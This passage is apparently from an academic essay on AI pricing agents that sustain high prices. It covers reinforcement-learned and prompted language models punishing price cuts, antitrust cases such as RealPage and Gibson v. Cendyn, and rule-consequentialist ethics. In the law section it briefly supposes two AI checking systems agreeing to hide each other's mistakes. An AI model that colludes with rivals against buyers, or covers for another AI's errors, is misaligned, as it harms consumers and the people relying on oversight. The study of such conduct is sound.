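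Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the same kind of algorithm more strictly. They trained 1,024 pairs, turned off learning, and confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then calculated each seller's best plan against its rival's fixed strategy, with no limit on how often it could cut its price. That plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%.

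They also explain why prices recover after a cut. Once learning stops, each pair of prices determines the next, and there are only 225 possible pairs. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. In those 914, prices would return after any disturbance, so their return doesn't show that a punishment has ended.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a pattern of reward and punishment in every simulation that reached equilibrium play. But its test also forces a seller to make the most immediately profitable reply, so it doesn't show whether a more elaborate plan would be profitable. Across the studies, Q-learners usually make a single price cut unprofitable. That is enough to enforce collusion against a seller that tries one cut and gives up, but not against one that can work out its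 rival's whole strategy.

Q-learners didn't punish deviations in Tran and Yu's other market, where traders privately know what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price against the traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. The Q-learners' trading was 86% of the way from the competitive to the cartel level, yet when one traded more aggressively, it earned more and its rival never reacted. Short-sighted learners traded even less, so the threat of retaliation can't explain the low trading. Random price movements sometimes made large orders look bad, and the algorithms stopped trying them. The problem disappeared when the algorithms also calculated what other orders would have earned, a remedy that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also studied in pricing.

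### What training teaches a small language model

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes choices more likely when they have led to higher profit. Their main model was Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. After training against one of three opponents, it played against a copy of itself:

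| Trained against | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | None | No |
| A copier, which charges the model's last price | 2.00 | None | Yes |
| A cheat, which keeps undercutting | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | Full match in those seven | No in four of those seven |

The model trained against a copy of itself and learned to set its price 0.50 above its cost. The copies never undercut each other systematically, so the model gained nothing in training from monitoring its rival's prices. The price it learned is close to competitive, and cutting it loses money even if nobody reacts.

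From training against the copier, the model learned that lowering its price would soon bring its rival's price down too, so it kept its price high. But the copier never cut first, and the model never learned how to respond when a rival undercut it. Tran and Yu describe the model as deterred, and all three training runs had this result.

The cheat normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third round on it undercut by 10–25% in about half the rounds. A price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds. To start one, the model had to charge at least 0.10 less than both the competitive price and the cheat's price, so no more than 1.37. A price war cost 27% of a round's competitive profit, but starting one after each cut would have earned the model 5% more over a 16-round episode than matching the cuts.

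The model did not learn to wage the price war in any of the nine runs. In each run, it tried the war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Matching the cut was easier to find, because the model only had to copy its rival's last price from the prompt. Matching was also profitable immediately, since the rival that had undercut it usually went back to the monopoly price afterwards.

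Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war, and in all four runs the model learned to respond that way itself. In three of those runs, though, the trained copies later did so mostly in situations like those in training. Q-learners that tried every price learned the same response without any replacements in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

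### The same profits with and without enforcement

The agents trained against the copier and most of those trained against the cheat charged 2.00 when paired with copies of themselves. Each seller earned about 0.333, one and a half times the competitive profit, while consumer surplus fell from 0.715 to 0.275. Only the cheat-trained agents make their cooperation conditional, but an observer could not tell this from these prices or profits.

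Suppose one seller drops its price from 2.00 to 1.80 for one round, raising its profit from 0.333 to 0.421. A copier-trained rival stays at 2.00, so the seller loses nothing later for having cut its price. Two such sellers each keep their prices high as if the other would react to a cut, though neither would. A cheat-trained rival drops to 1.80 in the next round, which can cost the undercutter more than it gained.

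Tran and Yu also paired a copier-trained agent with a cheat-trained one. Both again charged 2.00. The copier-trained agent lost money by undercutting, but the cheat-trained agent could undercut without consequence. Enforcement can therefore be one-sided even when both sellers charge the same price.

Matching a price cut only weakly deters undercutting. If both agents copy each other's last price, a single cut passes back and forth between them. The original undercutter gains 0.088 in one round and loses 0.097 in the next, so the cut is profitable unless its discount factor is above about 0.91. In three of the nine runs, a 10% cut was profitable over the nine rounds that Tran and Yu counted. In two others, the copies brought each other's prices down to cost or below. The agents enforced the high price in only four runs, two of them narrowly. Even in these runs, cuts of up to 5% were generally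 profitable, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, but cuts of 20% lost money.

### Prompted models, and the exception

Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game without training them first, and only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. With their own prompt, six open models charged average prices from 1.59 to 2.39, but most of these prices shifted relative to the benchmarks when the currency changed. With Fish and colleagues' prompt, the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b priced near the competitive level and responded to price cuts no more than the baseline did.

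GPT-5.2 played eight sessions of 100 rounds with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and kept notes. It matched 10% price cuts almost exactly, with an average response of 1.01 against a baseline of 0.37. When it was told to care only about the current round, its response fell to 0.45 and it charged almost exactly the competitive price.

But GPT-5.2 was worse at finding a profitable price to maintain than at responding to price cuts. Only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, at 1.81 and about 1.87. Another settled at about 2.56, well above the monopoly price, and prices in the other five were low, uneven or still falling. Average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

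Tran and Yu rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions and forced six more cuts in each. The rival again matched them in full, and undercutting lost money. They repeated the test at 1.81 with the same history and notes, but told the model to ignore future profit. Its response fell to 0.40, about the baseline. The cuts still lost about as much money as before, because the undercutter's own later prices changed too. Tran and Yu therefore couldn't identify punishment from profit alone, so they based their verdict on the size of the response.

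### Why talk of price wars is weak evidence

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, yet none of them retaliated. In the trading market, excluding rounds in which the asset was worthless, 79–84% of the messages between Qwen3-8B agents suggested acting together. None contained a threat against a rival that stopped cooperating, and the agents didn't respond when a rival did stop.

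A written plan to match price cuts is better evidence of punishment than a passing mention, but it doesn't establish that an agent will punish. Nine of GPT-5.2's 16 final plans contained a rule for matching a rival's lower price. One included the instruction "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Six of 40 plans by gpt-oss-20b also contained a matching rule, but that model didn't punish cuts in the test. GPT-5.2 no longer matched cuts in full when the experimenters kept its plans and changed only its goal.

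Fish and colleagues also found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they considered consistent with reward and punishment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar analyses to its own agents. But in Tran and Yu's experiments, a short-sighted version of gpt-oss-20b produced a correlation twice as strong as GPT-4's. A seller that chooses its best price for the current round will also tend to follow its rival, so the pattern can appear even when sellers ignore future rounds.

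Fish and colleagues' experiment with implanted plans showed that words can affect an agent's own price, but not that the agent would punish a rival.

### What the test can miss

The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and played only about 100,000 rounds in training. Larger models or longer training might produce other strategies. With only nine runs against the cheat, the true share that enforces could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from eight sessions, and Tran and Yu chose which two to re-test after seeing their prices. They didn't test GPT-4, whose behaviour prompted much of the debate, or leading models from other developers.

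Both markets are also highly simplified, and the forced cuts last only one round. An agent that punished only repeated or very large cuts could look harmless. The opposite error is possible too. The Q-learners show that a response that defeats one cut may fail against a longer plan.

Programs that read each other's code would need a different test. If each seller's program checks only whether the rival's code matches its own, it would not react to a forced price cut that left the code unchanged. An auditor would have to replace one seller's program in the copy of the market.

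The test also requires copying the market, which is rarely possible with a competitor's live software. Tran and Yu suggest using a replica or comparing similar markets. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose examining a map of how a fixed algorithm moves from one situation to the next. This doesn't require price histories or demand estimates, and some features of the map correlate strongly with a profit-based measure of collusion. But high profits don't prove that anyone punishes undercutting, so this correlation can't prove it either.

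### What would bring the price down

When two sellers both charge 2.00, buyers pay the same whether or not the sellers enforce that price. Enforcement matters when one seller considers a lasting cut. If its rival never reacted, the seller could lower its price to 1.69 and earn about 0.44 every round instead of 0.333, and consumer surplus would rise from 0.275 to about 0.42. If the rival matched the cut and both stayed at 1.69, each would earn only 0.30, so the seller would have no reason to cut its price.

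Better software, more experimentation or a new competitor could therefore bring down a high price if nobody punishes the seller who undercuts it. If a rival does retaliate, a remedy has to weaken that retaliation.

Changing which algorithms compete can lower prices even when it is unclear what keeps them high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched Q-learners from different training runs with learning turned off, average prices fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. The effect might not last if the algorithms kept learning, since Calvano and colleagues' rematched algorithms regained part of their lost profits.

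Changing the prompt is another way to intervene. Adding the line "Reference price: 1.34." lowered the price from 2.00 to 1.34 in all three copier-trained pairs and in most of the cheat-trained ones. A one-sentence instruction to ignore future profit nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's matching. But the firm that owns the agent writes the prompt, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add either line.

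## Whether competition law treats matching codes as an agreement

If firms won't make their own pricing agents compete, buyers have to rely on the law. When rivals charge the same high price, their liability in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom usually depends on whether they coordinated or merely adapted to each other. Two pairs of sellers could therefore run the same conditional code and charge the same price of 1.93, but only one pair would be breaking the law.

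### Agreeing and adapting

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Dorner cites the economist Joseph Harrington for the view that courts mostly read these three terms to mean "agreement". The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a meeting of minds and as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law whether or not prices rise.

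Sellers who have no agreement may lawfully watch each other and respond. Dorner quotes Judge Richard Posner, who explained that the Act doesn't require sellers to compete, but only forbids them to agree not to compete. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, thought it undesirable for firms to keep prices high because they expect rivals to do the same, but he saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

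The word "tacit" has two meanings here. In law, a tacit agreement still counts as an agreement even though the parties never state it. In economics, tacit collusion involves no agreement, so on its own it is legal.

EU law also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct, but may not have contact that reveals or influences what each will do next. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that the UK's Chapter I prohibition also covers agreements and concerted practices.

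Two sellers that privately show each other their pricing programs would probably be engaging in a concerted practice, because each reveals its future price to the other. There is no such contact when a seller works out a rival's pricing rule by changing its own public prices.

### Sellers who talk first

If two sellers discuss the copy-matching code and then both install it, they have agreed on a price, and the software only carries out the agreement. The CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. It calls such conduct unambiguously illegal.

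The law is less settled when only the agents talk, as in the simulated auctions where language models proposed minimum prices to one another. According to Dorner, both the legality of agreements that AI systems form without instructions to collude and the liability for them are controversial.

### RealPage's rent software

RealPage, a Texas company, licenses software that recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

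The government also objected to built-in rules called guardrails. One kept recommended rents from falling below a floor that depended on competitors' data, but let them rise above the corresponding ceiling. Another raised the recommended rent for a type of apartment once that type reached its target occupancy.

The complaint made three claims:

- The landlords and RealPage agreed to share and use sensitive information.
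- Landlords agreed with RealPage to use software that they knew would align their rents.
- RealPage monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for this software.

The second claim matters most for matching codes because it relies on each landlord's separate agreement with RealPage. But the government also alleged more traditional evidence, including meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

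RealPage settled in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. A federal judge had approved the settlement by May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms last seven years, though the government may end them after four:

- With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
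- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Any limit on price cuts must be the same size as the limit on increases, and each landlord must set it individually.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept a recommendation or reward them for doing so.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code.

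Common Dreams quotes a critic's objection: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The objection is persuasive in the running example, where a seller's matching rule needs no confidential data, only the rival's public price or published code. Such a rule could therefore satisfy the settlement's data terms.

The government has continued to rely on its theory of separate agreements. In September 2026 it proposed a settlement with Pinnacle, one of the property managers. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) repeats the allegation that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their prices. The proposed settlement would also bar Pinnacle from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product. Later that month, a group of states told the court that RealPage's federal settlement did not resolve their claims (Monterose, *States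 Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, 2026).

Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), said in their notice that the defendants denied wrongdoing and that the court had not decided who was right. The federal and class settlements restrict RealPage's software and compensate renters, but they don't establish that using the software was illegal.

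### Las Vegas hotels with the same software

In August 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on the use of a common pricing algorithm, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes. The court ruled for the defendants.

Visitors to Las Vegas sued several hotels that licensed price-recommendation software from Cendyn. According to the opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw), the hotels adopted the software at different times over about ten years. They didn't have to follow its recommendations, though Cendyn advertised that users accepted 90% of them. On appeal, the visitors dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. They never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

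The court held that separate licences followed by higher prices were not a restraint of trade. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what customers want. Each hotel can use the findings to charge more, but it still has the same incentive to compete. The court said the case would be different if the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, even if each hotel remained free to depart from them. In a 1960 case the court discussed, car dealers broke the law by agreeing on a price list as a starting point, although no dealer had to follow it.

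Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, sees a conflict between the Ninth Circuit's ruling and the Justice Department's position that could lead other appeals courts to disagree with the ruling. The American Antitrust Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case with a larger panel.

Two sellers that independently buy the copy-matching code from one supplier resemble these hotels, since they needn't talk or share confidential data. But the comparison with a research firm doesn't fit. When both sellers run the code, one that replaces it to undercut the other earns at most 0.223 instead of 0.337. The code therefore removes the incentive to undercut, which the court thought Cendyn's software left intact. The code also sets the price instead of recommending one, and the court left open whether delegating binding pricing decisions to a third party restrains trade. Buyers would therefore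 have a stronger argument than the hotel guests did, though they would still have to show that the licences restrained trade.

In the UK, the CMA warns firms against using a rival's algorithm if they can reasonably expect it to draw on competitors' confidential information, even if nobody has told them so. The algorithm's suppliers can be liable too. This warning also concerns confidential data, which a copy-matching code may not need.

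California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitor data, whether or not the data is confidential. It forbids firms to use or distribute such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting its prices. It also makes complaints under the state's antitrust law harder to dismiss, because plaintiffs don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The copy-matching code might count as such a method, but buyers would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. New York's law covers only rental housing, but it comes closer to banning a type of software, because it targets landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that combines several owners' data.

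### Publishing a code as an invitation

A seller could avoid both meetings and a common supplier by posting its code online for a rival to copy. According to Arnold & Porter, the US agencies argue that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can violate Section 1 without a direct agreement between competitors. A rival that installs the posted code looks like it is accepting such an invitation. The bidders who comply with a leader's smart contract could face the same argument, since they deploy the text it requires.

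The second seller could reply that it read a public document and chose the more profitable response. *Gibson* gives this argument some support, because the court said that hotels could know about their rivals' software and still adopt it independently. But the hotels bought a product with other uses, whereas the copy-matching code raises the price only if the rival has the same code. An American court could reasonably decide either way.

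Inviting a rival to collude can be legally risky even if the rival doesn't accept, because the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader than Section 1. In 2006 the Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, alleging that the company had used an earnings call to invite its only major rival to end a price war.

In the EU, a firm that stays silent after learning of an anticompetitive proposal may be presumed to have joined it. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. A code on a public website is a different kind of communication, but a firm that installed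 it would have done more than stay silent.

### High prices without a common plan

Suppose two firms separately give their language models the profit prompt, and the agents settle on prices well above 1.47. The firms have not agreed to anything, so in the United States they have probably not violated Section 1. An audit of how the agents respond to price cuts wouldn't change this, because matching cuts, as GPT-5.2 does, is evidence of enforcement but not of an agreement between firms. Firms that do agree to charge 2.00 break the law even if their agents would never punish a cut.

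The UK's CMA says it may also be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding. This would suit a market like German petrol, where researchers couldn't tell why margins had risen.

Firms might also use similar prompts without knowing it. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) asks regulators to clarify when this creates liability. The paper simulates two agents that can each make the same two products. When their prompt stressed efficiency, the agents divided the products between them within two rounds. With a more combative prompt, they had only partly done so after five. The paper describes just one ten-round run for each prompt, so the difference could be chance. Jain and Kiran also want firms to disclose their pricing prompts. This would help investigators if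 the prompts went to a regulator, but making them public could help competitors predict and match one another.

### Harrington's proposal

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington proposed banning certain pricing algorithms, whether or not firms had agreed to use them. Courts can't observe how a manager plans to react to a rival, so they look for communication between firms. But investigators can read an algorithm's code, or feed it different prices and record its responses. Harrington suggested using simulated markets to identify features that algorithms have when they collude but not when they compete, and then testing the effect of banning those features.

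A court can order a firm to remove a rule from its software, which partly answers Breyer's objection that a court can't order managers to ignore their rivals. The RealPage settlement already regulates price floors, training data and automatic acceptance of recommendations. However, RealPage consented to those terms, and they were written for one company's products. A general ban would need a definition that works across industries.

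Critics worry that a ban on reacting to rivals' price cuts would penalise ordinary competition. Even a seller interested only in immediate profit lowers its price somewhat when a rival does, and the ban would keep that seller's price too high. A ban on reacting too strongly would be better targeted, but regulators would need to estimate demand to know what counts as too strong. It could also apply to shops that match competitors' prices in full.

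Dorner concluded in 2021 that it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, though shared pricing systems might already justify legislation. Language models have since raised prices much faster than Q-learners, which weakens the argument for waiting. But most of the models Tran and Yu tested did not punish undercutting, so a ban on retaliation would often fail to address the cause of high prices.

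Explicit conditional codes seem easier to regulate than learned behaviour. A seller can have a competitive reason to read its rival's code, because predicting the rival's price lets it choose its most profitable reply. But a program that charges 1.93 only if its rival's code does too is giving up immediate profit on the condition that the rival does the same. A ban on such conditions would still let sellers respond to price cuts. It would not cover a prompted language model whose instructions contain no such condition, and investigators would still need some knowledge of demand to tell whether a price gives up profit.

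### People the law leaves out

American antitrust law lets people sue for three times their damages if illegal conduct has injured them in their business or property. An auctioneer that loses revenue to colluding bidders could have such a claim, and so could an overcharged buyer. But some victims have no overcharge to recover. The RealPage class covers people who paid rent directly to a landlord at a property using the software between October 2018 and November 2025. It excludes people who couldn't afford to rent at such a property and never did.

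The running market has similar victims. When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.93, buyers lose 0.39 per potential buyer. About 0.33 of this is the extra money paid by those who still buy. People who stop buying lose the other 0.06, and they would find it much harder to prove their loss.

Competition law does even less for people whose injury doesn't come from reduced competition. Suppose two delivery firms' agents coordinate their routes, which lowers costs and prices but sends lorries down a residential street at night. The residents lose sleep, though the firms may be competing as hard as before. Or suppose two AI systems that should check each other's work agree to hide their mistakes. This is a form of collusion against the people who rely on those checks, but no seller has raised a price or restricted supply. A ban on price-fixing would help neither group, though noise rules might help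 the residents and a contract might protect the people who rely on the checks.

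## Judging a code when buyers and other outsiders count

A pricing code can be legal and still leave buyers much worse off. Whether agents ought to run it is a moral question that depends largely on whose gains and losses count. The copy-matching code is better than competition if only the two sellers count, but worse if buyers count equally, and the damage grows as more agents adopt it.

### Adding up the gains and losses

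Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In a leading version developed by the philosopher Brad Hooker, the right code is the one with the greatest expected value if 90% of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it, after subtracting the burden of teaching it (Hooker and Fletcher 2008, *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, utilitarians add up all benefits and harms, giving equal ones the same weight no matter who receives them. Hooker also gives some priority to the worst off.

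For AI agents, running a code takes the place of internalising it. Suppose both sellers in the running market switch from "always charge 1.47" to the copy-matching code, and therefore to a price of 1.93. Per potential buyer, the results are:

| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.93 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' joint profit | 0.446 | 0.675 | +0.229 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 | −0.388 |
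| Total | 1.161 | 1.002 | −0.159 |

A designer who counted only the agents' principals would choose the copy-matching code for its gain of 0.229, but one who counted everybody would reject it because it causes a loss of 0.159.

Much of what buyers lose goes to the sellers. The total falls because some buyers stop buying the product, although it is worth more to them than it costs to supply. The lost sales had given buyers a benefit of about 0.06 and sellers a profit of about 0.10.

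### Loyalty to a principal

A seller might reply that its agent's job is to serve the seller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* distinguishes obligations we owe to particular people, such as those we have made promises to, from natural duties we owe to everyone. An agent's duty to its principal seems to be the first kind, and the agent has no similar duty to customers.

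Rule consequentialists can defend this loyalty. An agent that tried to work out what was best for everyone in each decision would often lack the information and would make mistakes. It would also be hard to trust. Few tenants would let an agent negotiate their rent if it might decide that the landlord needed the money more.

In a 1988 article on duties to fellow citizens, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that special duties are general duties that a community has divided up. Hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor spends a little time on every patient. On a crowded beach, the lifeguard should try to rescue a drowning swimmer because a hundred volunteers would get in one another's way. By the same reasoning, an agent may put its principal first because others are looking after everyone else.

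Goodin attaches a condition to this defence. States may press their own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone has an advocate. People without one become the responsibility of all, and a state is wrong to press its own side's claims strongly at their expense.

The buyers in the running market have no advocate, and their only protection is the rivalry between the sellers. The sellers' agents keep the price at 1.47 because each serves its own principal and not the other seller, so their loyalty benefits buyers. The copy-matching code ends this rivalry, so a seller that appeals to loyalty to justify the code is using an argument that holds only while the sellers compete.

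In his work on business ethics, the philosopher Joseph Heath similarly describes a competitive market as an arrangement that keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma for the benefit of others. Society lets firms pursue profit because competition turns that pursuit into lower prices and better use of resources. On this view, two sellers who cooperate to escape the dilemma defeat the purpose that justified letting them pursue profit.

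### Cooperation that buyers would welcome

A conditional code can also pass the test, as the code for exchanging delivery data does. It cuts each seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the sellers competing on price. The sellers together gain about 0.015 and buyers gain 0.088, so the total rises by 0.103. A designer who counted only principals would rank the cartel far above the data exchange, at 0.229 against 0.015, while one who counted everyone would rank the data exchange higher.

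A broader code might require agents to cooperate with their copies in everything, so that the sellers would fix the price as well as exchange data. With a unit cost of 0.9, their most profitable joint price would be about 1.90. Compared with ordinary competition, the sellers would gain 0.303 and buyers would lose 0.369, so the total would still fall by 0.066. The unit cost would have to drop to about 0.83 for the total to break even, and buyers would still lose half their surplus. Since the sellers could lower their costs by exchanging data without fixing the price, a rule consequentialist would prefer a code that permitted only the data exchange.

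### How many agents run the code

Two sellers who both run the copy-matching code are a special case. Suppose that a share q of all sellers' agents run it, the rest always charge 1.47, and agents meet in random pairs. Both agents run the code in a share q² of pairs, and only those pairs charge 1.93. The average loss per pair is therefore

0.159 × q²

while a firm that adopts the code can expect to gain

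0.114 × q

because its agent meets a copy with probability q.

When 10% of agents run the code, the average loss is 0.0016 and an adopter gains 0.011. At 90%, the loss is 0.129 and the gain is 0.103. A firm in this market never loses by adopting the code, and it gains more when more firms have already adopted it. The code could therefore spread even though each new adopter reduces the total.

Philosophers disagree about which level of acceptance should decide whether a code is right. Hooker chose 90% as a compromise, high enough that moral rules are still rules for the whole of society, and low enough that the code must include rules for dealing with people who reject it. Michael Ridge considers any single figure arbitrary and averages a code's value over all levels. Hooker and Fletcher object that one unusual level can distort an average. In their example, a code worth −10 at 1% and at 50%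 acceptance but 323 at 100% averages 101, which is higher than the average for a code worth 100 at all three levels.

In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Holly Smith proposes judging each code at the level of acceptance where it does the most good, since those who teach a code can influence how many people accept it. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, points out that a code may be unlikely to reach that level. His earlier proposal weights each level by its probability. He also mentions judging codes at 100% acceptance or at the level where they do worst.

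The table applies these methods to the copy-matching code and to a version of the data exchange in which every participating agent needs a secure link costing 0.04. A seller gains only 0.008 from the exchange, so somebody would have to require or subsidise the link. Each figure in the table is the change in the total compared with ordinary competition.

| Level of acceptance used | Copy-matching code | Data exchange with link |
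|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.129 | +0.012 |
| 100% | −0.159 | +0.023 |
| Average of all levels | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| The code's best level | 0 (nobody runs it) | +0.023 (everybody runs it) |
| The code's worst level | −0.159 | −0.016 |
| Levels weighted by probability | Negative if anyone is likely to run it | Depends on the probabilities |

The dispute doesn't change the verdict on the copy-matching code, which doesn't improve on competition at any level of participation. It does determine the verdict on the data exchange, which raises the total only if more than about 78% of agents take part. Below that, too many agents pay for a link and then meet a rival that has none. The choice of method therefore matters most for codes that would help outsiders but need many participants.

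Assuming random pairing probably understates the harm the copy-matching code would do early on. If 10% of agents run the code and pairs are random, one pair in a hundred is a cartel. If local rivals all buy from the same supplier, so that adopters meet only each other, one pair in ten is a cartel and the average loss is ten times as large. Tobia argues more generally that a code's value also depends on assumptions about how people will teach and enforce it. Those assumptions differ for software, because a supplier could install a pricing code for all its customers in one update, whereas Hooker and Fletcher note that society has to teach its moral rules to every new generation, which takes considerable effort.

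### Agents that reject the code

The figures for copy-matching also depend on the assumption that agents without the code charge 1.47. Smith argues that rule consequentialists tend to overlook what such "rejecters" would do, and that there is no reasoned way to choose an assumption about them. She constructs a case in which one code is better if rejecters follow self-interest and another is better if they follow conventional morality.

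Her objection applies to the running market if we ask how much good or harm the copy-matching code does. Suppose the rejecters always charge 1.93. An agent with the copy-matching code responds by charging 1.47, which raises the total for that pair from 1.002 to 1.076. The first agent to run the cartel's code in a market full of high-priced sellers would therefore help buyers.

The ranking of the two codes stays the same, however. An agent that always charges 1.47 treats those rejecters as the copy-matching code does, and it also charges 1.47 when it meets its own kind. It therefore stays ahead of the copy-matching code by 0.159 × q², whichever fixed price the rejecters charge. Only rejecters that treated the two codes differently could change this.

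Smith's other objection concerns rules that depend on what other people do. Hooker's and Ridge's theories seem to need such rules, because the right conduct often depends on how many others are doing their part. Smith imagines three factories on a river that stays healthy if at most one of them discharges waste. The code tells each owner to burn waste if exactly one of the other two is burning it, and otherwise to discharge it. The owners all follow the code if all three discharge, which pollutes the river, but also if two burn and one discharges, which keeps it healthy. She concludes that the code has no determinate value even when everyone accepts it.

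The rule "charge 1.93 if the rival's code will charge 1.93, and otherwise charge 1.47" has the same defect, because both sellers comply with it at either price. The total is 1.002 if both charge 1.93 and 1.161 if both charge 1.47, so the rule has no single value. Writing the rule as a program can remove the ambiguity. Two copy-matching codes charge 1.93, as do two FairBots, while two copies of CUPOD charge 1.47. Smith's objection is therefore less damaging for program code than for moral rules in ordinary language. It still applies to written instructions to a language model, because nobody can calculate their effects without knowing how the model will interpret them.

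### A conditional code with an impartial aim

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proposed a conditional rule that serves everyone and not just those who follow it. An agent that followed it would:

1. be ready to join others in producing the best results;
2. identify the other agents that are willing, understand the situation and can identify willing partners themselves;
3. find out how everyone else is going to behave;
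4. work out the best joint plan for the willing agents, given that behaviour;
5. do its part in the plan.

Regan's main example involves two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If each does what is best given what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 6, because pushing alone would lower the result to 0. If Whiff follows whatever rule would be best for everyone to follow, he pushes, and the result is 0 if Poof doesn't. Under Regan's rule, two willing people push and get 10, while a willing person paired with an unwilling one doesn't push and gets 6.

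Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) notes that rule-based theories easily fail this test when only one agent satisfies them. Regan proves that any theory that tells agents only which acts to perform fails it. His own rule passes because it also requires agents to have the right attitudes and to recognise one another.

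Recognising suitable partners looks circular, since a suitable partner must itself be able to recognise suitable partners. Regan answers this with a decision procedure that ends after a finite number of steps. FairBot's designers solved a similar problem with Löb's theorem.

An agent with copy-matching code cooperates with its copies to benefit only the principals of all these agents. Regan's rule also restricts cooperation to suitable partners, but those partners aim to benefit everybody. If the only prices are 1.47 and 1.93, an agent following his rule would charge 1.47 against any rival, because that price gives the higher total welfare whatever the rival charges. The total is 1.161 rather than 1.076 if the rival charges 1.47, and 1.076 rather than 1.002 if the rival charges 1.93. The restriction to suitable partners would matter in decisions that resemble the two buttons, for example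 if the sellers had to choose a common plug for their chargers and a mismatch would make both products useless.

Few firms would install such an agent, because if it could choose any price, it would choose 1.00, where the total reaches its maximum of 1.176 and the sellers earn nothing. Regan says his main concern is theory, not practice. His rule allows little of the loyalty that makes an agent worth having. Rule consequentialism permits an agent to favour its principal within rules that are good for everyone, so it is a more practical standard for commercial agents.

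### Profits, poverty and fair prices

Sellers' profits also go to people, including shareholders, employees and pensioners. The comparison accounts for this by giving a unit of profit the same weight as a unit of consumer surplus. Even if the buyers owned both firms in equal shares, they would still lose overall, because they would gain 0.229 as owners and lose 0.388 as customers.

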